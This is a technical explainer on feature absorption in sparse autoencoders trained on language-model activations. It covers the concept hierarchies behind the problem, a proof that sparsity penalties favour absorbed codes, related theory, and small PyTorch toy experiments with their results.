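# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders trained on hierarchical concepts

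## Sparse autoencoders, concept hierarchies and the failure called absorption

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the neural networks that researchers use to translate a language model's internal activity into concepts a person can read. Suppose one unit of an SAE appears to stand for "this word starts with S". It fires on "sand", "seven" and "silver" but not on "short", because a second unit, the one for the word "short", also carries the information about the first letter and leaves the first unit nothing to add. Examining the first unit alone doesn't show this, so a researcher who sees that it doesn't fire could wrongly conclude that the word doesn't start with S.

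### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which must contain whatever the model has computed about that token. Looking at single neurons reveals little of this information, because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

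The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to many concepts has two parts. First, models seem to represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and when several concepts are present at once, their directions add up. A feature is a concept that the model itself represents this way. Second, a network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely present. This is called superposition, and it is the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The features' directions then interfere slightly with one another, and a single neuron responds to many features.

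Both parts are still hypotheses about real models, but absorption can occur even if both are true. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), the paper that named the problem, demonstrated it in artificial data where every feature is a separate direction by construction.

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

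$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The $W$s are learned matrices, the $b$s are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function whose output is never negative. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, which fires on an input when its value is above zero. Earlier papers often used "feature" for both the latent and the concept. Chanin and colleagues use "feature" only for the concept, because absorption is a mismatch between latents and concepts.

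Every latent has two directions. Its row in the encoder matrix determines when it fires, and its column in the decoder matrix is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. The two need not match. A latent can add the pure "starts with S" direction while its encoder contains an exception for one particular word, and someone who inspects only the decoder will not see that exception.

The dictionary is the full set of latents with their decoder directions, and its width is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries between 512 and 131,072 latents wide on a single-layer model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries up to 16 million latents wide on OpenAI's GPT-4.

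### How training keeps the code sparse

Training minimises a loss that usually has this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with a lot of activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to trade for a sparser code. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input, so a low L0 means a sparse code. One SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for its Gemma 2 models, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so roughly one latent in 280 fires on a typical token.

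The original way to get sparsity is to penalise the L1 norm, which is the sum of all the latent activations. This works, but it also shrinks the activations that survive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shrinkage with JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so the user chooses L0. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. In its tests, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.

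Absorption occurs under all four, and all four favor codes with few active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to what the underlying model does. Sparsity is included because people have tended to find codes with few active latents easier to interpret, but in some situations the sparsest code isn't the readable one.

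### Parents, children and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues define concept hierarchies by implication. Feature $f_1$ is the parent and $f_2$ the child if $f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$, meaning that the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "comma" is a child of "punctuation mark", and "Lily" and "Jane" are both children of "female name". In the example used throughout the literature, the child is the word "short" and the parent is "starts with S", because "short" always starts with S but most words that start with S are not "short".

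The activation for the word "short" contains both the parent and child directions. An SAE with one latent for each concept has to reconstruct both directions, and it can do so in two ways.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latents firing on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal code | Fires on every word that starts with S; writes "starts with S" | Fires on "short"; writes "short" | 2 |
| Absorbed code | Fires on words that start with S, except "short"; writes "starts with S" | Fires on "short"; writes "short" plus "starts with S" | 1 |

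Both codes rebuild the activation perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same. But the absorbed code uses less of what *C²R* (2026) calls the sparsity budget, because it fires the child alone rather than parent and child together. Latent 1 is the main latent, the one that best tracks the general concept, and latent 2 is the absorbing latent. Sometimes the main latent still fires, but more weakly than it should, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption.

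Gemma 2 2B can still spell "short", and its activations encode the word's first letter, so the gap is in how the SAE represents those activations.

Absorption can also hide the hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to find parent and child latents, which is to look for pairs where the child fires only when the parent does. Under full absorption, this search would miss the pair "starts with S" and "short", because the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire when the "short" latent does. *Tree SAE* adds a second condition, based on what the latents reconstruct.

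*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature absorption" for something close to the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues meant when they introduced the term. In *HiPACE*, a parent concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction, and the specific concepts lose their separate latents. In the original sense, the specific latents survive, but the general latent fails to fire on some inputs where its concept is present.

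### Two neighbours: splitting and composite latents

Feature splitting was known before absorption and is less of a problem. In splitting, a general latent in a small dictionary is replaced in a larger one by several narrower latents that each make sense. Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in a Gemma Scope SAE for the model's first layer, where two latents represent "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital. Together they cover the concept, and a person can state the rule that divides them. In absorption, the main latent still appears to represent a concept such as "starts with S", but it fails to fire on particular words that follow no such rule and that nobody would think to check.

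Researchers disagree somewhat about how harmless splitting is. Chanin and colleagues think it isn't necessarily a problem, since the pieces are easy to identify and users sometimes want a finer division. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more concerned in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If "punctuation mark" splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model uses. The general direction remains only as a component of each specific latent's decoder direction.

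On this view, feature splitting and absorption have the same geometry, since in both, narrow latents carry part of the general concept's direction. Absorption is arguably worse than complete splitting, which leaves no general latent, because it leaves one that is right most of the time and that a user may therefore trust.

Unlike absorption, composite latents do not require a hierarchy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square". The larger SAE's code is sparser, even though the two features merely occur together and neither implies the other.

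Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, showed this in a very simple setting, with two sets of two features and one feature from each set in every input. Their SAEs mostly learned the pairs. Anders, Neo and colleagues partly concede that features which always appear in pairs may as well count as pairs if their strengths also move together, but the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently. Showing the features singly in 75 percent of the inputs helped, though not reliably.

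Real latents don't always sort neatly. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one, and it broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Those are things that Einstein implies, so this latent has the decoder of an absorbing latent. Whether it absorbs anything depends on a separate fact, namely whether a general "scientist" latent exists and goes quiet when Einstein comes up. (A dictionary that is too small has a further failure, feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.)

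### Checking a latent against something else

To tell whether a latent should have fired, researchers need an independent way to check whether the concept was present. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. A good probe for "starts with S" also provides a direction in activation space, which researchers can compare with each latent's encoder and decoder directions.

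A k-sparse probe works on the latents instead and may use only $k$ of them. To choose the $k$, Chanin and colleagues first train a probe with an L1 penalty and keep the latents with the largest weights. They then fit an ordinary probe on those alone. The method helps detect splits. For the letter L, going from one latent to two improves the probe's score by around 0.08, because the second latent covers the other letter case, and each further latent adds less than 0.01.

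A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Ablation tests this by setting one latent's activation to zero, running the rest of the model, and measuring how the output changes. If zeroing the "short" latent lowers the probability the model gives to S as the first letter of "short", then that latent was carrying first-letter information that the model used.

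The scores are the standard ones for any detector. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. If a test contains 100 words that start with S, and a latent fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. Absorption lowers recall. It is easy to miss because people usually interpret a latent by reading the examples that activate it most strongly, which cannot include words on which it failed to fire.

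### Where the name came from

Researchers noticed the missing firings before they had a name for them. Bricken and colleagues, who introduced the term "feature splitting" in October 2023, found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) didn't fire on all base64 strings. They could explain this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, and the next size up had three. One preferred letters, one preferred digits, and the third responded to strings that encode ordinary text.

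The July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported less reassuring results. Researchers asked Claude, the company's language model, to search 160,000 snippets of text for passages where a given concept was highly relevant. They then checked whether the latent they had earlier matched to that concept fired anywhere in the passage. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire in most of the passages. The brain science latent, for example, did not fire at all in a passage on why nerve fibres in the central nervous system fail to grow through scar tissue. The researchers found other latents active on the missed tokens, including one that fires very close to the word "brain", where the original latent often does not. This pattern would fit absorption and ordinary splitting equally well, and the update includes no test to distinguish the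 two.

Chanin and colleagues supplied one in September 2024, in a project for the research programme LASR Labs. They studied first letters, where nobody can dispute which words count as positive cases. They coined the term "feature absorption" for what they found and offered it as a partial explanation of the poor recall that others had reported. An early version of *A is for Absorption* presented the work as a case study in spelling. The final version, an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, makes the much broader claim that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy.

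## Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The claim that optimising for sparsity causes absorption rests on a short proof in the appendix to *A is for Absorption*. Chanin and colleagues define a family of SAEs that varies continuously from the ideal code to the absorbed one. Every SAE in the family reconstructs its inputs perfectly, but the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases.

### The proof, step by step

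There are two features, a parent $f_1$ (say, "starts with S") and a child $f_2$ (say, "short"). They are orthogonal vectors of length 1. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and the activation vector is the sum of the features present. The child implies the parent, so it never occurs alone. Both features are present with probability $p_{11}$, the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, and neither the rest of the time.

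The SAE has one latent for each feature and no biases. Its activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption.

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the ideal code, and $\delta = 1$ gives the fully absorbed one.

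Now feed in the word "short", whose activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The two latents fire at

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1 - \delta$$

$$z_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(f_2\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1$$

and the decoder adds up what they write:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The $\delta$ cancels because the child latent supplies whatever share of "starts with S" the main latent stops supplying. The other two inputs are easier because they don't involve $\delta$.

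| Input | Probability | Main latent | Child latent | Reconstruction | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + f_2$ ("short") | $p_{11}$ | $1-\delta$ | 1 | exact | $2-\delta$ |
| $f_1$ (another S word) | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | exact | 1 |
| neither | the rest | 0 | 0 | exact | 0 |

Weighting each L1 cost by its probability gives the expected sparsity cost:

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls linearly as $\delta$ rises, with slope $-p_{11}$. If 5 percent of inputs contain both features and 20 percent contain the parent alone, the penalty is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ for the ideal code and $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$ for the fully absorbed code.

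Reconstruction error is zero all along the path, so only the sparsity penalty changes the loss. Any positive penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore favors absorption. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the absorbed code's advantage but never reverses it.

The saving of 0.05 equals the frequency of the child and doesn't depend on how often the parent occurs without the child. If a parent has many children, there is a separate saving for each child, and the savings add up if the children never occur together (as two words can't occupy the same token).

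### Closing a loophole in the calculation

In the proof, absorption may lower the L1 penalty only because the child's decoder column is allowed to grow. At full absorption that column is $f_1 + f_2$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, while every other column has length 1. Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an SAE with no limit on its decoder can always lower its L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and stretching the columns to compensate. Many SAEs therefore hold every decoder column at length 1.

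The following check is this reference's own and does not appear in *A is for Absorption*. Divide the child's decoder column by its length, $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. To write the same vector as before, the child latent must now fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the expected cost becomes

$$p_{11}\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right] + p_{10}$$

At $\delta = 1$, with the same frequencies, this cost is $0.05 \times 1.414 + 0.20$, or about 0.271. The loophole therefore accounted for roughly two fifths of the saving, and the rest is real. The cost also keeps falling as $\delta$ increases, because its slope, $p_{11}\left(\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2} - 1\right)$, is negative for every $\delta$.

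| $\delta$ | L1 cost, columns free to grow | L1 cost, columns of length 1 | Average number of the two latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

Some SAEs leave the column lengths free and penalise each activation multiplied by the length of its column. Dorrell proves that this has the same optimal solutions as fixing the lengths, up to rescaling, so the third column of the table covers those SAEs too.

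The smaller saving arises because the direct route is shorter than two sides of a triangle. Going from zero to $f_1 + f_2$ along the two features takes two steps of length 1, while going along the diagonal takes one step of length 1.414. More generally, when decoder columns have length 1, the activations on an input must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. The three inputs have lengths 1.414, 1 and 0, so without a bias, the activations of any exact code must sum to at least 0.271 on average. Full absorption reaches this minimum, so for this small problem it has the lowest sparsity penalty of any exact code without a bias, not just of those in Chanin and colleagues' family.

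The diagonal is shorter for any two features, but a hierarchy matters because it reduces the number of latents needed. If the features were independent, there would be three non-zero inputs, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$, and two latents can't point straight at all three. The SAE would need a third latent, which is how the composite "blue square" latents of a larger dictionary arise. In a hierarchy where $f_2$ implies $f_1$, $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, which leaves only two non-zero inputs. Two latents are then enough to give each input its own latent, so absorption requires no extra width.

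### L0 penalties and TopK

Unlike the other two columns of the table, the last column, L0, stays at 0.30 until $\delta$ reaches 1, where it drops to 0.25. For any $\delta$ below 1, the main latent still fires on "short", and a latent that fires at 0.01 adds as much to L0 as one that fires at full strength.

An L0 penalty is thus lower for the absorbed code than for the ideal one, but it doesn't decrease gradually between them. With JumpReLU, the drop happens at a smaller $\delta$. Once the main latent's activation of $1-\delta$ falls below its threshold, JumpReLU sets it to zero, which reduces L0 by one and leaves a squared reconstruction error of $(1-\delta)^2$. With a threshold of 0.1, that error is at most 0.01.

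TopK SAEs have no sparsity term in the loss, but they still absorb because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose $k = 2$, and the token "short" also carries a third feature, such as "follows a comma", that is orthogonal to the others and has strength 1. The ideal code needs three latents but can use only two, so it drops a feature, which leaves a squared error of 1. The absorbed code covers the letter and the word with one latent and the comma with the other, so its error is zero.

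Chanin and colleagues give this explanation for absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, and their numbers support it. Their inputs contained 2.14 active features on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorbing the one parent into its child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, just under the limit. Because BatchTopK applies the limit to the whole batch, a latent saved on one input can be used on another.

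This argument only works when the limit is tight. With $k = 3$ in the comma example, both codes would reconstruct the activations perfectly and nothing would favor absorption. But SAEs trained on language models almost always leave something unexplained. The L1 SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, left between 11 and 26 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

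### Why the encoder and decoder stop matching

In the ideal code, each latent's encoder and decoder point in the same direction. In the fully absorbed code, the main latent has encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$, while the child latent has encoder direction $f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1 + f_2$. In both latents, the two directions are 45 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.71.

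A latent's encoder and decoder directions differ because the encoder determines when the latent fires, while the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. A decoder column has to contain whatever is missing from the reconstruction when its latent fires. The main latent fires only when the parent feature appears without the child, so its decoder column contains only the parent. The child latent fires alone on "short", so its column has to contain everything about "short" that the SAE represents, including the first letter.

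If the main latent's encoder row were $f_1$, its dot product would be 1 on both "silver" and "short", so the latent could not be active on "silver" and inactive on "short". Subtracting $f_2$ from the row reduces the dot product on "short" to zero. If the child latent's encoder row matched its decoder, $f_1 + f_2$, the latent would fire on "silver", "sand" and every other word that starts with S. Its row therefore has to leave out the parent feature, $f_1$.

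For every $\delta$, each encoder row has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder column and 0 with the other latent's column. The encoder therefore inverts the decoder, so the reconstruction is exact no matter how much the SAE absorbs. $\delta$ stops at 1 because beyond that point the main latent would need a negative activation to cancel the surplus of $f_1$ from the child latent, and ReLU can't produce one.

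Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could detect absorption without labels by looking for this mismatch. The signs would be a negative trace of the child in the main latent's encoder and a positive trace of the parent in the child latent's decoder. They warn that an SAE's encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons, so a mismatch alone would be weak evidence of absorption.

### What the proof takes for granted

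Chanin and colleagues conclude that training will favor absorption "assuming the SAE learns or is constrained to these forms". Their proof compares solutions along one chosen path, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find that path or follow it to the end. It also relies on several simplifying assumptions, some of which affect the conclusion.

The argument assumes strict implication, meaning that the child never occurs without the parent. If the child sometimes occurs alone, the child latent still adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$ to the reconstruction, which then includes a parent component that the input lacks. The squared error is $\delta^2$ on each such input, so the best $\delta$ depends on how common the exceptions are and how heavy the sparsity penalty is. In a toy SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained with 5 percent exceptions, a weaker form of absorption still occurred.

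The argument also assumes fixed strength. A child latent that has absorbed its parent writes the two in a fixed ratio. Suppose the child is present at strength 1 and the parent at strength $m$. If $m$ is at least $\delta$, the main latent can supply the rest of the parent by firing at $m - \delta$. If $m$ is smaller, the child latent writes too much of the parent and nothing can subtract the excess. Raising $\delta$ above the weakest strength at which the parent occurs therefore increases reconstruction error. If an SAE keeps $\delta$ below that point, its main latent fires weakly on "short", which is partial absorption. The table above suggests why this might happen. With columns of length 1, the benefit of going from $\delta = 0.9$ to $\delta = 1$ is only about 0.001, so even a small increase in reconstruction error can outweigh it.

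The proof also assumes that the child has its own latent from the start. If the dictionary is too small for that, the more likely failure is feature hedging, which is caused by the reconstruction term rather than the sparsity penalty.

### A more general result

Dorrell drops the assumptions of orthogonality, fixed strengths and a single family of solutions. Dorrell keeps the L1 penalty and the decoder columns of length 1, but assumes nothing about how the data arose. The aim is to find what must be true of any code that small changes can't improve.

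For a parent latent and a child latent whose decoder directions are at an angle $\theta$, the part of the condition that matters here is

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{\text{parent latent off}} \frac{z_c}{\bar{z}_c}$$

where $z_c$ is the child latent's activation and $\bar{z}_c$ is its average over all inputs. The right-hand side looks only at inputs where the parent latent is silent and asks how strongly the child latent ever fires on them.

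If the latents form a strict hierarchy, the child latent never fires on those inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. The inequality then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning the two directions are identical. An optimal code therefore can't contain both an ideal "starts with S" latent and an ideal "short" latent, whatever the angle between them.

The absorbed code easily satisfies the inequality. In the worked example with columns of length 1, the child latent fires at 1.41 on 5 percent of inputs, always while the main latent is off. Its average activation is 0.071, so the right-hand side is 20, while the left-hand side is only 0.29.

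In a strict hierarchy, the parent latent is always active when the child latent is. Training can therefore take a small first step from $\delta = 0$ by slightly lowering the parent latent's activation on exactly those inputs and letting the child latent make up the difference. If the child also occurred without the parent, the same adjustment would require the parent latent's activation to be negative on those inputs, which isn't possible.

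On this account, absorption is a kind of feature splitting. Both turn overlapping concepts into categories that exclude one another, and in absorption one of the categories is "starts with S, but isn't any of the words with their own latent". Dorrell also shows that more width doesn't remove the incentive. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on an input, a single latent pointing in the direction of that input would reconstruct it with a smaller L1 penalty. An unlimited dictionary would therefore end up with a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data. Zhang and colleagues also derive a threshold for L0 penalties, but they use the other sense of "absorption", in which the children collapse into the parent.

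Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2 small. Roughly 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Violations appeared when the SAE processed text unlike its training data. One latent that responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that a latent for words like "as" became its strict child. In English text, such grammar latents almost always fired when the foreign-word latent was off.

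This agrees with the theory but is a fairly weak test, because one token on which the child latent fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent of tokens still produced no violations, but a latent for a single word such as "short" would usually still be too rare to be included. The theory's condition is also necessary but not sufficient for an optimal code, so passing it doesn't prove that a code is stable. Dorrell also studies ideal codes, in which the activations can take whatever values minimise the loss, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. This makes no difference in the two-feature example, because the encoder in Chanin and colleagues' proof (with the child's row rescaled) produces the ideal values exactly.

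### Does training reach the optimum?

A different line of theory treats absorption as a place where training can get stuck. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs, transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input) and crosscoders (which reconstruct several sets of activations at once). They don't assume that features are orthogonal, but they do assume that features are so rare that the loss is close to what it would be if each appeared alone. They analyse only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.

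Their first result is that perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the features. When there are more latents than features, many different dictionaries reach zero error, and some of them contain none of the true features. The second result concerns partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help. In their simplest example, one latent fires for both of two features and writes half of each, while the other latent is dead, and the error is well above zero.

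A third theorem concerns absorption. If some encoder can produce a latent that fires for every breed of dog, then some encoder can also produce one that fires for every breed except one, such as the Border Collie, while a separate latent fires for that breed. Tang and colleagues connect such patterns to their partial minima. But the theorem only establishes that the pattern is possible. It does not show whether the pattern is better than the alternatives or explain why the Border Collie latent would take over the general "dog" direction.

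Better optimisation should get rid of absorption if it occurs because training gets stuck at a solution with a higher loss, but will find absorption more reliably if the absorbed solution has the lower loss. For a strict hierarchy under a sparsity penalty, the calculations above support the second explanation, because the absorbed code reconstructs the input perfectly and has a lower total loss than the ideal one.

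Training won't necessarily reach the optimal solution. Plascencia (2026) tested whether it does in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using an experiment specified in MAIS, a collection of open mathematical problems in AI safety. MAIS includes a proof that, for two nested features and ideal codes, the best dictionary is the fully absorbed one, with one latent on the parent and one on the normalised sum of parent and child. Plascencia's data had 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, and the share of features in parent-child pairs varied. The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty.

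In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the true features, and no latent met the test for a merged pair. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but most of their latents did not match any true feature. For a typical true feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true codes.

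These runs show that training need not find the optimal code, but they are weak evidence against absorption in practice. The failure was just as complete when the data contained no hierarchy, so it wasn't specific to parent and child features. The SAEs were also hardly sparse, with between 23 and 48 percent of their latents firing on a typical input, compared with well under 1 percent in the Gemma Scope SAE described earlier. Plascencia lists the simple encoder, the large number of features, the finite sample and the course of training as possible causes, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE, trained on only four features in 50 dimensions, did learn the absorbed code.

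## Producing absorption in a small artificial model

Chanin and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data. They chose the features, so they knew which latents should fire on each input. The experiment needs no language model and is easy to repeat.

### The setup and the control run

The data has four features, numbered 0 to 3. Each is a random direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, orthogonal to the other three, so there is no superposition. Feature 0 fires on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each, always at strength 1. An input is the sum of the features that fire. In PyTorch, a batch of `n` inputs takes a few lines:

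```python
V = torch.linalg.qr(torch.randn(50, 4)).Q.T   # make once, then reuse
on = torch.rand(n, 4) < torch.tensor([0.25, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05])
# hierarchical run only:
on[:, 1] = on[:, 0] & (torch.rand(n) < 0.20)
inputs = on.float() @ V
```

The SAE has four latents, one for each feature. Chanin and colleagues trained it on 100 million inputs with SAELens, an open-source library, using an L1 coefficient of 3e-5 and a learning rate of 3e-4. Other code may need a different L1 coefficient, because the coefficient's effect depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared error over the 50 dimensions.

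After training, they compared each latent's encoder and decoder directions with the four true features. Running the SAE on a few handmade inputs also helps show when each latent activates.

In the control run, all four features fire independently, and the SAE recovers each one perfectly in its own latent, whose encoder and decoder both match the feature. A failure in the next run therefore can't come from too few latents, overlapping directions or too little training.

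In the control, features 0 and 1 still occur together on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25 percent of inputs, but feature 1 occurs without feature 0 on 3.75 percent. If feature 1's latent also added feature 0 to the reconstruction, it would be wrong three times out of four, and the reconstruction error would outweigh the small gain in sparsity.

### Making feature 1 depend on feature 0

The hierarchical run differs from the control only in that feature 1 fires on 20 percent of the inputs that contain feature 0 and never on any others. Its overall rate is still 5 percent, so rarity can't explain any difference in the results. The worked example in the proof uses the same frequencies.

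This time the SAE learns the absorbed code. One run of this setup gave the following activations:

| Features present | Main latent (feature 0) | Child latent (feature 1) | Latent for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, feature 0 is present at full strength, but the main latent does not fire. The child latent fires at 1.42, almost exactly $\sqrt{2}$, which is the length of the two features' sum. The theory predicts this value for decoder columns of length 1.

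The main latent's decoder still matches feature 0 perfectly, but its encoder now has a negative component along feature 1. Features 2 and 3 keep clean latents, so absorption affects only the parent and child. As a detector of feature 0, the main latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. Feature 0 is present in 25 percent of inputs, and the latent misses it in 5 percent. The reconstruction is still nearly perfect, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. Bussmann and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger toy tree, where an ordinary SAE's parent latent didn't fire when its children did.

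One way to test whether a bad starting point causes the absorption is to start the SAE at the correct solution and then train it, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) does in a related toy model with one parent feature and three child features. If the SAE still ends up absorbing features, the starting point isn't the cause.

### When the parent's strength varies

Real features probably don't always fire at the same strength. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the strength of feature 0 vary around 1.0, with a spread of 0.1, and kept everything else fixed. (They call the 0.1 a variance, but in the original run it was a standard deviation.) The result was partial absorption:

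| Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | Main latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The activations are enough to work out what each latent contributes. If the child latent's decoder column has length 1 and the latent supplies feature 1 at full strength when it fires at 1.27, the column must contain 0.79 of feature 1 and about 0.62 of feature 0. So whenever the child latent fires, it adds about 1.27 × 0.62 = 0.78 of feature 0, regardless of that feature's true strength. The main latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the child latent adds slightly too much, and the main latent stays off because it can't subtract the excess.

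The child latent stops at 0.78 because writing a full 1.00 of feature 0 would be too much on about half of the inputs where it fires. At 0.78, which is 2.2 standard deviations below the average strength, it writes too much on only about 1.4 percent of them. The resulting code is slightly less sparse than under full absorption. When both features have strength 1, the activations add up to 1.49, compared with 1.41 under full absorption and 2 for the ideal code. The SAE therefore gets almost nine tenths of the possible reduction in total activation while keeping nearly all of its accuracy.

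Partial absorption is easy to miss when checking only whether the main latent fired. Here the latent still fires on nearly every input that contains both features, but at about a fifth of its usual strength, so a detector that ignores weak activations would miss most of these firings. Graded absorption also occurs outside toy models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) reports both a hard form and a continuous, "soft" form in SAEs trained on visual data.

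### When the child sometimes appears alone

Another variation relaxes the hierarchy so that feature 1 appears with feature 0 in 95 percent of cases and alone in the other 5 percent. Both features always have strength 1. In Chanin and colleagues' run, the main latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 was alone. The absorption was partial and weaker than in the previous experiment.

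How far it goes depends on the sparsity penalty. The same group trained this toy with two L1 coefficients:

| Features present | Main latent, 5e-3 | Child latent, 5e-3 | Main latent, 2e-2 | Child latent, 2e-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

With the larger coefficient, the main latent doesn't fire when both features are present, but reconstruction is worse when feature 1 appears alone (last row). In that case, the child latent fires at 0.70 and adds about 0.5 of each feature to the reconstruction. Half of feature 1 is missing and half of feature 0 is wrongly included, so the squared error is about 0.5, compared with about 0.13 for the smaller coefficient.

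But such inputs are just 5 percent of the child's appearances. On the other 95 percent, the stronger penalty reduces the sum of the activations from 1.68 to 1.40. Once the penalty is heavy enough, this reduction outweighs the bad reconstruction on the 5 percent.

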